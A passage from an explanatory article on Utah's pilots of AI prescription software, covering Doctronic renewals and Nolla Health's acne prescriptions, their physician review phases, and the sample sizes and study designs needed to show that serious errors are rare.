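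After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. In August, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which doctors supervise the software, so its results up to then cannot show what happens without a doctor.

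Utah has since gone further by letting software write first-time prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health began offering them in October for eight acne creams and gels, and that the state kept the Doctronic pilot but removed two drugs. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the software sends them, the next 400 patients' weekly after they are sent, and at least 10% each month after that. Each prescription carries the name of a clinician who didn't write it, which could make that clinician a liability sink. However, the licensing board chose a physician to oversee the reviews this time.

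According to Holland & Knight, Nolla's software can move to the next phase only if it agrees with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and never misses a "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not have the drug. But 100 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes, as with the audit of AI Consult. Software that missed a hard stop in 1% of patients would have a 37% chance of passing the second test. A blood thinner would need a stricter test, though a low-risk cream may not.

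### What would justify removing the clinician

Agreement with doctors is a poor test of whether software can replace them. A mistake that both make counts as a success, and a correct answer that only the software gives counts as a failure. A better study would compare decisions about the same patients made by the software alone, by a clinician alone, and by another clinician who has the software's advice. It would use consecutive patients from the clinics that will use the software. Experts would judge each decision against what later happened, without knowing who made it.

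These invented results for 10,000 patients show why the study has to record more than accuracy.

| | Clinician alone | Model alone | Clinician with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 600 | 300 | 400 |
| Serious errors | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Clinician's time per patient | 5 minutes | None | 3 minutes |

The model alone makes the fewest errors, but removing the clinician from the last arrangement would add 12 serious errors while preventing 112 minor ones and saving 500 hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a serious error is than a minor one, and on what the clinic would do with 2,000 more appointments.

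The hospital should also look at which patients the serious errors affect. Suppose 15 of the model's 20 serious errors are among 1,000 frail patients who take many drugs, and a clinician using the model would make only 3 in that group. Among the other 9,000 patients, there are 5 serious errors with or without a clinician. If a clinician reviews only the 1,000 frail patients, the total is 8, the same as if they reviewed everyone, and the hospital saves 450 of the 500 hours. This is the best argument for removing clinicians from some decisions but not others.

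Such a study can compare decisions, but each patient receives only one treatment. To learn whether patients do better, researchers would have to randomly assign them to care with or without a clinician's approval, and include people who would otherwise have had no care. For prescription renewals, they would count hospital admissions and missed doses as well as drug errors. Utah's AI office has begun to consider what ordinary care involves. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it examined whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and compared the information available to the software with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

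It takes many patients to show that serious errors are rare. If researchers see none in n patients, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. A study would therefore need about 3,000 patients without a serious error to support the claim that the rate is below one in 1,000. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, doctors were to check renewals for 250 patients at the start of the Doctronic pilot. Even if they found no serious errors, that sample could rule out only rates above about 1.2%.

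The same arithmetic limits what spot checks can detect once clinicians no longer review every renewal. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and doctors check 10% at random, they will see on average one of every ten dangerous renewals, by which time the patient may have taken the drug. A programme that relies on sampling also needs reports from pharmacists, a simple way for patients to complain, and a link to hospital records to show whether its patients are becoming ill.
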